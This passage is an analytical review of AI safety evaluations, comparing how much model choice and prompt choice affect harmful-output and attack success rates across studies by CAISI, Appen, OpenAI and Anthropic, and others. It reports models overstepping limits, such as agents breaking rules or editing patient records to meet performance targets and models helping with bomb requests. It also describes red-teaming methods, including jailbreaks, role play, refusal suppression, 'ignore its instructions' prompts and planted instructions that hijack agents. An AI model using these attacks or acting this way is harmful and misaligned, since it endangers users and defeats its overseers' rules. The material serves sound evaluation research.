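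The second analysis also gives the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes, for pairs of vendors that answered the same prompts. If prompts differed only in how dangerous they were, all vendors would tend to fail on the same ones and every correlation would be positive. The correlation is 0.431 between Anthropic and OpenAI but −0.224 between Anthropic and DeepSeek, so Anthropic was slightly less likely to fail on the prompts that DeepSeek failed on. That would be a large model-by-prompt interaction, and, as the project points out, it would mean that the choice of prompts can change which vendor looks worse. The evidence is weak, though, because several pairs shared fewer than 30 prompts and the project did not correct for testing 27 pairs.

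### Simulated mental health crises

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) attributes 96.1% of the variance in safety to "system-level factors" and 3.1% to the user's demographics. It concludes that the choice of model matters substantially more than who the user is.

The study began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to serious harm, covering addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 expanded these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes, and wrote messages in which each user's condition worsened over three to five stages. Four models replied to the messages: GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Sao10K Euryale, a community-modified model popular for companionship and role play. GPT-5-mini then classified each reply by whether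 it made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. The statistical analysis excluded the neutral replies, which left 125,715 message-response pairs.

The 96.1% combines three factors: the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis. The last two are part of the prompt's content because they are features of what the user writes. The total cannot show whether the model or the prompt matters more, because it would be the same if the model explained 90% and the other two factors 6%, or the reverse.

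It is also unclear what the 96.1% is a percentage of. It may be a share of the explained variation rather than of all variation. If it were a share of all variation, it and the 3.1% for demographics would leave less than 1% for chance, so these factors would predict almost every reply. They clearly don't, because Gemma's replies to homicide scenarios, for instance, improved the situation 38% of the time and worsened it 61% of the time. The paper also reports a regression beside this figure, but it includes only demographics and crisis stage, not model or harm type. Its pseudo R², a measure of fit on which zero means that the predictors don't help, is 0.011.

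The study's other figures allow a rough comparison of models with types of harm. Excluding neutral replies, 76.7% of the four models' replies about depression improved the situation, compared with 45.3% for both homicide and addiction, a gap of 31 points. Calculated the same way, the gap between GPT-5 and Euryale is at least 46 points at every stage of crisis. The best and worst models in this study are therefore further apart than the easiest and hardest types of harm reported, the reverse of the pattern in Aymara's averages.

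The choice of models and prompts probably explains much of the reversal. All the scenarios concern people in psychological distress, a far narrower range than Aymara's, which runs from copyright to child abuse. One of the four models was adapted by its makers for role play, and the researchers ran all four without a system prompt. Four models also give little idea of how much models vary in general.

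The models also received somewhat different prompts, because each saw its own earlier replies along with the same user messages. By the last stage, a model that had encouraged a delusion was answering in a different context from one that had challenged it. This effect is part of a model's behaviour over a whole conversation, but it inflates the difference between models in a comparison of single replies. The judge, GPT-5-mini, may also have favoured GPT-5's style because both models come from the same vendor.

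### Official and laboratory comparisons

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published several comparisons of Chinese and American models. In the newest, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), but they did not report a rate of harmful output. They also switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure capability, so the results cannot be used to compare the strength of the safeguards.

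CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares models' safeguards. CAISI gave each model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with a jailbreak. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused most of them both times. But it complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 could therefore look cautious or permissive depending on which of the three prompt sets a reader consulted.

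In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that covered capability and political censorship but not misuse. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the testers asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The language of a prompt can therefore change one model's responses considerably, although this is a different kind of output from the harm discussed here.

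CAISI found the widest gap in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), the same DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as frontier American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from its task.

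The 86-point gap in CAISI's test is far larger than the 34-point gap between the best and worst models in Aymara's. But every request in CAISI's test was overtly malicious and came with the same kind of jailbreak, so the gap is little help in judging how much the prompt matters.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in mid-2025 and published the results that August. Each company ran its own internal tests through the other's API, with some external filters relaxed. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. In one test, it took conversations in which red teamers had made particular OpenAI models ignore their system prompts, and replayed them word for word to the other models. The Claude models did very well. OpenAI says this was to be expected, because the attacks were designed for its own models and the Claude models may have other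 weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

That test used identical prompts, so it meets the definition of a crossed design, but it still favours one vendor because of how the testers found the prompts. If they keep only prompts that drew harmful output from Model A, Model A's harmful-output rate on the set will be high by construction, and any other model will tend to look safer than it would on prompts chosen without reference to either model.

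In its half of the exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic used an AI agent to hold long conversations with each model, starting from 250 seed prompts, and had Claude Opus 4 score the results. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) say the absolute scores are not meaningful because they depend so heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice of seeds, but that clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour. The agent improvised its side of each conversation, so no two models received the same text beyond the opening scenario.

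The clearest differences in cooperation with misuse were between individual models rather than between the two companies, so the vendor alone would have been a poor predictor of which models would help. When a system prompt encouraged cooperation, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with requests such as recipes for bombs. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4 resisted more than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but showed many of the same behaviours. Anthropic similarly reports, in a separate study of over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing principles, that models from the same company respond very differently to many of the scenarios.

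### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the two rates estimate would be worth comparing even if we knew them exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of incoherence from research on Llama 2, a model from 2023. A published comparison gave one attack a success rate of 89% and a rival attack 31%, but the first had up to 392 tries at each request and the second had one. To show how much the extra tries could contribute, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests, with no attack, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted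 as a success.

For measurement validity, the main threat is a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The rate that the study will report, on average, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, two models each give harmful responses 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. Since equal accuracy doesn't ensure a fair comparison, the paper recommends reporting the judge's errors separately for each model.

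#### Aymara

Aymara's comparison of models is coherent in most respects. Each model answered the same 226 prompts once, and the same policies defined a violation. The population that the prompts represent is less clear. One program wrote them from ten policies, and Contreras acknowledges that people might write more varied ones. The ranking may not hold for the prompts that a company's own users send.

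The evidence on validity is good overall but limited for any one model. Humans checked about 11 responses per model, of which about seven would be harmless. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly flags about 6% of harmless responses on average. If that rate were actually zero for one model and 12% for another, checking seven harmless responses from each would probably not reveal the difference, and the second model's harmful-output rate would be about 10 points too high relative to the first. An error of that size could easily reorder the top six models, whose scores lie within about 3 points of each other, but it could not explain the 34-point gap between first and last.

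#### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

In the hacking test, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the result for whichever worked best. This comparison measures what an attacker with access to public jailbreaks could get from each model. Because the jailbreak was not the same for every model, the results cannot show how the models respond to the same text, and they cannot go into a table that divides the variation between models and prompts.

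Choosing the best of many attacks can also bias the result upwards. Suppose each of 30 jailbreaks really works on 10% of requests. If a tester tries them all on the same 30 requests, the luckiest one will succeed on about 22%, assuming their successes are independent. CAISI avoids this in its test of agents by using one set of scenarios to choose each model's best attack and another to measure that attack's success.

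The larger difference is in the safeguards. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services with the vendors' safeguards switched on, including specialised filters where the vendor used them. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no added filters, and warns that the Chinese vendors' own services might give different results. The comparison is fair for a company that intends to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but for one that would buy access from Z.ai, it may count missing filters as a weakness of the model.

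Academic comparisons can also mix setups. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) compared nine systems, including Claude Opus 4 through a programming interface, GPT-4o and Grok 3 through their websites, and Llama 4 Scout as open weights. It included DeepSeek V3 both as a website and as weights, but the two were releases from different months, so a difference between them could come from either the website's setup or the weights.

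CAISI's judge labelled each response as fully compliant or not, which may not capture how harmful the response is, so CAISI also counted how many of the relevant details each one contained. For GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak on the hacking requests tended to reduce that number. A jailbreak can thus get a model to answer while making the answer less useful to the attacker, and a compliance rate alone would show only the first effect.

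## Red-team experiments with human raters

Software judged the responses in most of these vendor comparisons, as is normal in red teaming. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found only three that used human annotators to decide what counted as harmful. In an experiment at Appen, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, Van Doren and Ford used people both to write the attacks and to judge the results. They gave every prompt to every model and published enough of their statistical analysis to compare the effects of model and prompt directly.

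### The 2025 experiment

The 26 red teamers wrote 363 scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version combining text with an image, which gave the 726 prompts. Of these, 334 concern illegal activities, 256 unethical activities and 136 disinformation. In one scenario, the user asks for a pop singer's home address and tells the model not to say it isn't allowed to share that information. The text version names the singer, and the image version shows her picture.

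In May and June 2025, Appen sent all the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. Newer models have since replaced all four, so their rates of harmful output describe older models. Seventeen trained annotators rated the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them. The analysis excluded annotators' ratings of responses to prompts they had written themselves, which left 47,408 ratings, or about 16 per response.

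| Model | Attack success rate | With image | Text only | Estimated log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 7% | 14% | −3.54 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 8% | 30% | −2.64 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 45% | 32% | −0.80 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 61% | 64% | 0.92 |

The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but the published rates match the share of individual ratings above 1. A rating of 2, which the scale describes as minor and negligible harm, thus counts as a successful attack. Counting only ratings of 3 or more lowers the rates to about 6% for Claude, 15% for GPT-4o, 31% for Qwen and 53% for Pixtral. The models stay in the same order, but Pixtral's rate becomes about nine times Claude's instead of about six times.

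When a model refused, the red teamers could revise the prompt and send it again. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it probably made the rates higher than first drafts alone would have.

### Models and prompts on the log-odds scale

Van Doren and Ford used a mixed-effects logistic regression to predict whether a rater marks a response as harmful, with random effects for prompts and raters. The fixed effects are the model, the format, the attack strategy, the harm category and how the prompt combines text with an image. The regression allows the effect of the format to differ between models.

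The paper uses this regression to test whether models and formats differ. It does not test whether models vary more than prompts, but its published estimates make that comparison possible. The variances calculated below for models, strategies and categories do not appear in the paper.

The last column of the table gives each model's estimated log-odds with the other factors held in balance. The four values average −1.52, so their variance is

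[(−3.54 + 1.52)² + (−2.64 + 1.52)² + (−0.80 + 1.52)² + (0.92 + 1.52)²] / 3 = 3.9

The regression estimates the variance between prompts at 3.7 after accounting for the average effects of category, strategy and format. The estimates for the three harm categories range only from −1.78 (illegal activities) to −1.13 (disinformation), a variance of about 0.1. The estimates for the six named strategies range from −3.01 (telling the model to ignore its instructions) to −0.92 (role play), a variance of about 0.5.

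In this experiment, knowing the model helps predict a harmful rating far more than knowing the harm category, and about as much as knowing the exact prompt. The estimated chance of a harmful rating is 14% for illegal activities and 24% for disinformation, compared with 3% for Claude and 72% for Pixtral. For GPT-4o, it is 1% for a prompt one standard deviation milder than average and 33% for a prompt one standard deviation more dangerous than average.

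These percentages describe a typical prompt, so they can be well below the attack success rates, which average over all the prompts. For example, GPT-4o's log-odds of −2.64 correspond to about 7%, but its attack success rate was 19%. The average is higher because an unusually dangerous prompt can raise a 7% rate by tens of percentage points, while an unusually mild one can lower it by at most seven.

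The 3.7 slightly understates how informative the exact prompt is, because anyone who knows the prompt also knows its strategy and category. Adding the variances for those two back gives about 4.3. The regression also appears to treat the two versions of each scenario as a single prompt, so the 3.7 leaves out any difference between them beyond the usual effect of format. If the regression had counted them separately, the standard error for that effect would have been at least 0.14, but the paper reports 0.07.

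### How much the tie depends on the models chosen

Leaving out Pixtral reduces the variance between models from 3.9 to about 2, roughly half the variance between prompts. Leaving out Qwen raises it to 5.6, well above the variance between prompts. Replacing one of the four models could therefore have made either prompts or models clearly matter more in the paper's results.

With only four models, the 95% interval for the variance between models is about 1.3 to 55, using the chi-squared formula given earlier. The interval for the variance between scenarios would be about 3.2 to 4.3 if all 363 were independent. The true ratio of model variance to prompt variance could therefore be anywhere from about one third to more than ten.

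Even that calculation assumes that the models were drawn at random. Van Doren and Ford chose them to represent developers in different regions and different approaches to safety, so they probably differ more than randomly drawn models would. The prompts, however, were all attacks in three categories. Including the ordinary messages that make up most of a company's traffic would increase the variance between prompts, because those messages almost never draw a harmful response.

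The variance among the four models' estimates also depends on the format, at 6.2 with images and 2.7 with text alone. The paper gives a single prompt variance for both formats, and the models vary more than that with images and less with text alone.

Most of this difference comes from two models. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable to text than to images, and Qwen was the reverse. With images, Qwen's attack success rate was more than five times GPT-4o's, but with text alone the two were within 2 percentage points of each other. A test in only one format would have missed this model-by-prompt interaction. Its cause is harder to identify, because adding an image sometimes changed the request. In one pair, the text-only prompt was a request to explain why Covid-19 was a hoax, while the wording that accompanied the image was a request to describe the picture.

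### Problems with the analysis

The regression has no random effect for the combination of a model and a prompt. If Claude happened to give a very harmful response to one prompt, all 16 or so raters would read the same text, and most would mark it as harmful. The regression would treat their ratings as nearly independent evidence about Claude, although they are mostly redundant.

This makes the standard errors too small. If each response has m ratings, and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same response that the regression leaves unexplained, the true standard error is larger by a factor of about

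√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 16 ratings and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error should be multiplied by about 3, or by 4 if the raters always agree. The paper reports a difference of 0.90 in log-odds between GPT-4o and Claude, with a standard error of 0.05. That difference would still be clear if the standard error were four times as large, at 0.2. On image prompts, Claude's advantage over GPT-4o is 0.29, with a reported standard error of 0.08. Multiplying that standard error by 4 gives 0.32, which is larger than the advantage, so the experiment may not show which of the two was safer with images.

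The missing term also affects the comparison between models and prompts. Each scenario has eight responses, one for each combination of model and format. If the part of the log-odds specific to each response has a hypothetical variance of 4, it adds 0.5 to the variance of the scenario's average. The regression will count most of that as a difference between prompts. Leaving out the term also pulls all the log-odds towards zero, but this affects the ratio between models and prompts less because it happens to both.

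The reporting also has discrepancies. Pixtral's coefficient relative to GPT-4o is 4.27 in the text but 4.67 in the table. The table must be right, because the paper's separate estimates for the two models on image prompts are 0.83 and −3.84, which differ by 4.67. The error doesn't affect the variance calculated above, which doesn't use the coefficient. The text also lists role play, refusal suppression and strategic framing as effective strategies, but only role play differs significantly from the baseline strategy of adding noise. The p-values for the other two are 0.155 and 0.061, and larger standard errors would only have raised them.

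### The same scenarios in English and Spanish

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four successor models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni) on the 363 scenarios between October 2025 and January 2026. Two native speakers translated the prompts into Mexican Spanish and a third checked the translations. Each model received every scenario in both languages and in two formats. Nine American raters judged the English responses and nine Mexican raters judged the Spanish ones, giving 52,272 ratings in all.

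The Bayesian analysis starts with a rough estimate of the size of each effect and updates it with the data. It estimates a separate average for each combination of model, format and language, and again gives prompts and raters random effects. The standard deviation of the prompt effects is 1.74 in log-odds (a variance of 3.0) for attack success, and 1.80 when the outcome is the full five-point rating.

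Ford and colleagues conclude that the specific prompt accounts for more of the variation than the model does. They support this with the prompts' standard deviation, but do not calculate one for the models. The published differences between the models imply a variance of 1.4 for attack success. The table compares the variances in this experiment with those in the earlier one. In both columns, the variances for models, strategies and categories are calculated from published estimates.

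| Source of variation | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Prompts | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Attack strategies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm categories | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Raters | 0.4 | Not reported |

The conclusion is correct for these four models, since the prompts vary about twice as much as the models do. It is less certain for models in general, because the interval around 1.4 runs from about 0.5 to 20.

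Both experiments used the same scenarios, and the variance between prompts changed fairly little, while the variance between models fell by more than half. The ratio of prompt variance to model variance rose from about one to about two, more because the newer models were closer together than because of any change in the prompts. Part of the fall in model variance comes from averaging over two languages. In English alone, the variance between the newer models is 1.8.

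The category label predicted harmful output no better in the second experiment. None of the differences between illegal, unethical and disinformation prompts was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, three categories are a coarse division, and both experiments left out subjects such as self-harm and sexual content, on which models might differ more.

### Whether language changes the ranking

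| Model | Attack success rate in English | Attack success rate in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |

The models ranked differently in English and Spanish. Pixtral was the most vulnerable model by a wide margin in English, but slightly less vulnerable than Qwen in Spanish. GPT-5 was clearly less safe than Claude in English and as safe in Spanish. Claude and GPT-5 were safer than the other two in both languages, so a buyer choosing between, say, Claude and Qwen would have made the same decision in either language.

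The evidence that the gap between Pixtral and Qwen changed from English to Spanish is stronger than the evidence that their order reversed. In log-odds, Pixtral was 1.31 above Qwen in English and 0.25 below it in Spanish. This analysis also lacks a random effect for each combination of model and prompt, and with nine ratings per response, its standard errors could be up to three times too small. If they were that far off, the interval for the Spanish difference would just include zero, but the shift of about 1.56 between the languages would still be large compared with its error.

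The two languages had different raters, whose standards may have differed. Ford and colleagues argue that a more lenient Spanish panel would have lowered every model's rate and could not have reversed the order of two models. This argument assumes that the panel was equally lenient about all kinds of harm. The Mexican raters might have been more lenient about the kind that Pixtral tended to produce and stricter about Qwen's. Having bilingual raters judge both sets of responses could test this.

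Ford and colleagues also report that verbal tricks became less effective in Spanish while attacks using harmful images became more effective. They take this as evidence that safety training in English works differently on words and pictures. The published figures do not establish that pattern. For role play, the reported odds ratio between Spanish and English is 0.45, but the separate estimates for each language show that this is relative to prompts that add noise. In log-odds, role play was 1.17 above noise in English and 0.38 above it in Spanish, and exponentiating the difference between those gaps gives 0.45. Role play was therefore less effective relative to noise in Spanish, but this does not by itself show how much the effectiveness of either changed.

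The figure of 1.58 for harmful images is also relative to images with embedded text. Across all image prompts, attack success was lower in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (26.7%). Another problem with the explanation is that role-play attacks should have worked better in Spanish if safety training had taught the models to recognise them only in English. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that translation may also have made some of the role play less persuasive.

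### Agreement between raters

In the 2025 experiment, agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 overall. An alpha of 1 means that raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. By model, alpha was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.79 for Qwen, 0.69 for Pixtral and 0.53 for Claude. Taken at face value, this would mean that the rate for Claude, the safest model, was also the least reliable.

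Most of the disagreement about Claude did not affect the comparison. Annotators marked complete refusals separately from other responses rated 1, and more than half of their disagreements about Claude were over which of these two labels applied. Neither counts as a successful attack. Disagreements about Pixtral were more often about how severe a harm was. These can change the average rating, but they affect attack success only if one of the ratings is 1.

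Alpha also tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same. If almost every response gets a 1, raters would agree very often by chance alone. This leaves little room for agreement above chance, so a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply. The English ratings in the 2026 experiment show this effect. Gwet's AC2, the third measure in the table, is less sensitive to this imbalance.

| Model | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
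|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 70.5% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Pixtral Large | 52.3% | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed exactly more often on Claude's responses than on Qwen's, but alpha is much higher for Qwen. By exact agreement and AC2, ratings were more consistent for the two safer models. Raters chose the same label for Pixtral's responses only about half the time, so its harm scores depend more on who the raters were.

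Raters also differ in how strict they are overall. In the 2025 regression, the variance between raters is 0.43, about a ninth of the variance between prompts. A rater one standard deviation stricter than average would mark a borderline response as harmful 66% of the time instead of 50%. Like a prompt's main effect, the difference in strictness largely cancels out when models are compared, but it affects the estimate of any one model's rate of harmful output.

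The 2026 paper comparing English and Spanish panels does not report the spread between raters, but its intervals for the difference between the panels imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 or less in log-odds. This may understate the spread among raters in general. Ford and colleagues had 12 English raters available and kept nine, to match the Spanish panel in size, age and gender. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), in which 12 English raters judged the same models on the same prompts, reports an attack success rate of 19% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 11% from the panel of nine.

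## The same prompts given to successive versions

Vendors replace their models often, so a company that has measured how often one version produces harmful output soon has to decide how far to trust that rate for the next version. The vendor's name remains a useful predictor if an update changes the rate only slightly, but the company has to redo all its testing if the update changes the rate as much as switching vendors would.

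### Appen's retest

In 2026, Appen gave the 726 prompts from its 2025 red-team experiment to a newer model from each of the same four vendors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Twelve raters each judged all 2,904 responses on the same five-point scale. Appen reported that the attack success rate rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen.

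The table shows rates recalculated from the published counts of ratings, first by Appen's definition of success (any rating above 1) and then without ratings of 2 (negligible harm).

| Family | Older version, rated 2 to 5 | Newer version, rated 2 to 5 | Older version, rated 3 to 5 | Newer version, rated 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.7% | 19.1% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT | 19.2% | 26.6% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
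| Qwen | 38.6% | 33.9% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 54.9% | 53.4% | 43.4% |

The families rank in the same order in every column. By Appen's definition, the gap between Claude and Pixtral was 52 points among the older models and 36 among the newer ones, while no family's rate changed by more than 9 points. The gap between GPT and Qwen shrank from 19 points to 7, so they could switch places if it shifted by the same amount again.

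Ratings of 2 account for most of the increase for GPT and Claude. They grew from 4% to 14% of GPT's ratings and from 5% to 11% of Claude's. Without them, Claude's rate rose by only 2.5 points and GPT's fell.

Knowing the vendor helped predict the newer models' rates, but less than the stable order might suggest. Guessing that each of the four new models would match its predecessor gives an average error of 7 points, compared with 11 points for guessing the older models' average of 33% for all four.

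Appen also fitted a regression to all 82,256 ratings from both rounds. Its published estimates imply a variance in log-odds of about 1.8 between families and 0.14 between versions of the same family, averaged over the two prompt formats. The variance between prompts was 2.3. In these data, updating a model changed the ratings far less than switching vendors or prompts did. But the family figure comes from only four families, and the fitting procedure did not fully converge.

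Averaging over formats also obscures a large change between GPT versions. The attack success rate rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% on text-only prompts. A company whose users upload images could not have relied on the older model's record to predict how often attacks would succeed on the newer one.

The retest gives conflicting figures for the older models. Its table lists Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 9%, but Van Doren and Ford originally reported 11%, which matches the retest's own counts of ratings. Claude's rise was therefore about 8.5 points rather than 10.

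The retest's text gives much lower rates, under 3% for Claude and 4% to 7% for GPT-4o. Several of these figures match the original regression's estimates for a typical prompt, which are not comparable with the newer models' raw rates. Comparing the two would suggest that Claude's rate had risen at least sixfold, when it had less than doubled.

### Raters, refusals and old prompts

Different people judged the two rounds, 17 in the first and 12 in the second. If the second panel was stricter, every newer model would look worse than it was. That alone could not explain why measured harmfulness rose in two model families and fell in two, but it could have produced the rises.

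Ford and colleagues' comparison of English and Spanish suggests that the change of raters affected the results. With their panel of nine English raters, the attack success rates were 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.1% for GPT-5, almost the same as for the older versions. If those nine were among the retest's twelve raters and judged the same responses, the other three must have marked about 43% of Claude's responses and 52% of GPT-5's as harmful. Their ratings would account for nearly all of the rise in Claude's rate and all of the rise in GPT's. The falls for Qwen and Pixtral would be larger with the panel of nine, at 7 and 12 points, and the order of the model families would stay the same.

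The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often. Default refusals, meaning generic replies such as "I can't help with that", fell from 63% of GPT's ratings to 0.4%, and from 13% of Claude's to about 1%. A longer reply is more likely than a generic refusal to contain a detail that some raters consider mildly harmful, which may be why ratings of 2 became more common. Most of GPT's default refusals were replaced by other harmless replies, which rose from 18% of its ratings to 73%.

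Appen attributes Claude's low rates to frequent refusal, but default refusals make up only a small share of Claude's ratings in either round. That share is approximate because raters often disagreed about when the label applied to Claude.

The red teamers wrote and revised the prompts against the older models, which probably biased the comparison in the other direction. The prompts suit those models' weaknesses, so the newer models should look safer on them than on new attacks. That could explain part of the fall for Pixtral and Qwen, but not a rise for GPT or Claude.

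*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) shows how large this bias can be. It used an automated search to evolve new attacks against each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Attacks that drew harmful content from one generation did so from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. On Gemma 4, the newest, attacks from earlier generations worked at most 2.8% of the time, but attacks evolved against Gemma 4 worked 12.3% of the time. Appen's prompts use general tricks such as role play, which may carry over better than attacks evolved against one model.

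The Gemma study also found that safety did not improve steadily. Freshly evolved attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2 (2024), 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The search ran only three times for each Gemma generation, which is too few to establish the differences statistically.

### Old and new versions of nine product lines

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared more model families and used the same panel of four language models to judge old and new versions. Its 40 scenarios test a different kind of harm, in which the user makes an ordinary request but the agent can meet its performance target only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualify, and it has permission to edit the patients' records.

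Each scenario has two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only describes the target as desirable. This gives up to 80 runs per model. A run counts as a violation if the judges' median severity score is at least 3 out of 5.

| Product line | Versions | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT | 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
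| GLM | 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max and 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Grok | 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax M | 2 and 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate fell in five product lines and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling error. Claude, GPT and GLM had the three lowest rates in both generations, in the same order. Predicting that each new model will match its predecessor gives an average error of about 8 points, compared with 13 for predicting the older models' average for every new model. This result is close to the one from Appen's data, although the harms, the judges and most of the vendors are different.

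Two predictions were much further off than the average error suggests. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in about one run in five, when GPT-5.1's record would have predicted about one in 16. Grok went from the third-highest rate of the nine to the highest by a wide margin. So even if a vendor's record is a reasonable guide across many updates, it can still mislead a company about the update it is about to install.

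Li and colleagues ran every model with randomness set to zero and did not have people check the judges' scores. The judges were models from four of the vendors under test, but the main results left out any scores a judge gave its own runs. Including them would have changed the classification of only 1.9% of those runs.

### Crisis conversations with three OpenAI models

An update can make a model safer in one respect and less safe in another. When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that its newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

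A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Every model received the same short system prompt and the same messages, regardless of its replies. Each model went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 responses in total. A language-model judge scored the responses from 1 to 10 on six aspects of safety, including crisis detection (recognising danger and responding appropriately) and advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals).

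| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, average | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection, average | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Crisis detection, standard deviation | 2.26 | 1.64 | 1.03 |
| Advice safety, average | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Advice safety, standard deviation | 1.05 | 1.51 | 1.56 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. Crisis detection improved and became more consistent, while advice safety declined and became less consistent. Reliability, which covers factual accuracy and suitable referrals, fell slightly, from 8.93 to 8.67. The study's overall score, which combines all six aspects, did not differ significantly, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed these changes.

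The gaps between the models were also much larger at some points in a conversation than on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman treat the smaller standard deviation as a sign that GPT-5-mini is more predictable. But each model's standard deviation covers 70 conversations, five for each of 14 scripts, so it combines differences between scripts with differences between repeated runs. A model that handled ten scripts well every time and four badly every time would have a large standard deviation, yet anyone who knew the script could easily predict its performance. Part of GPT-4o's inconsistency is therefore due to the prompt.

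The script also affected advice safety more than the choice of model did. In a conversation where the user applies guilt and emotional pressure to get unsafe medical advice, the three models scored 7.58, 5.84 and 6.46. Each score is at least two points below that model's average, while the three averages differ by at most 0.42.

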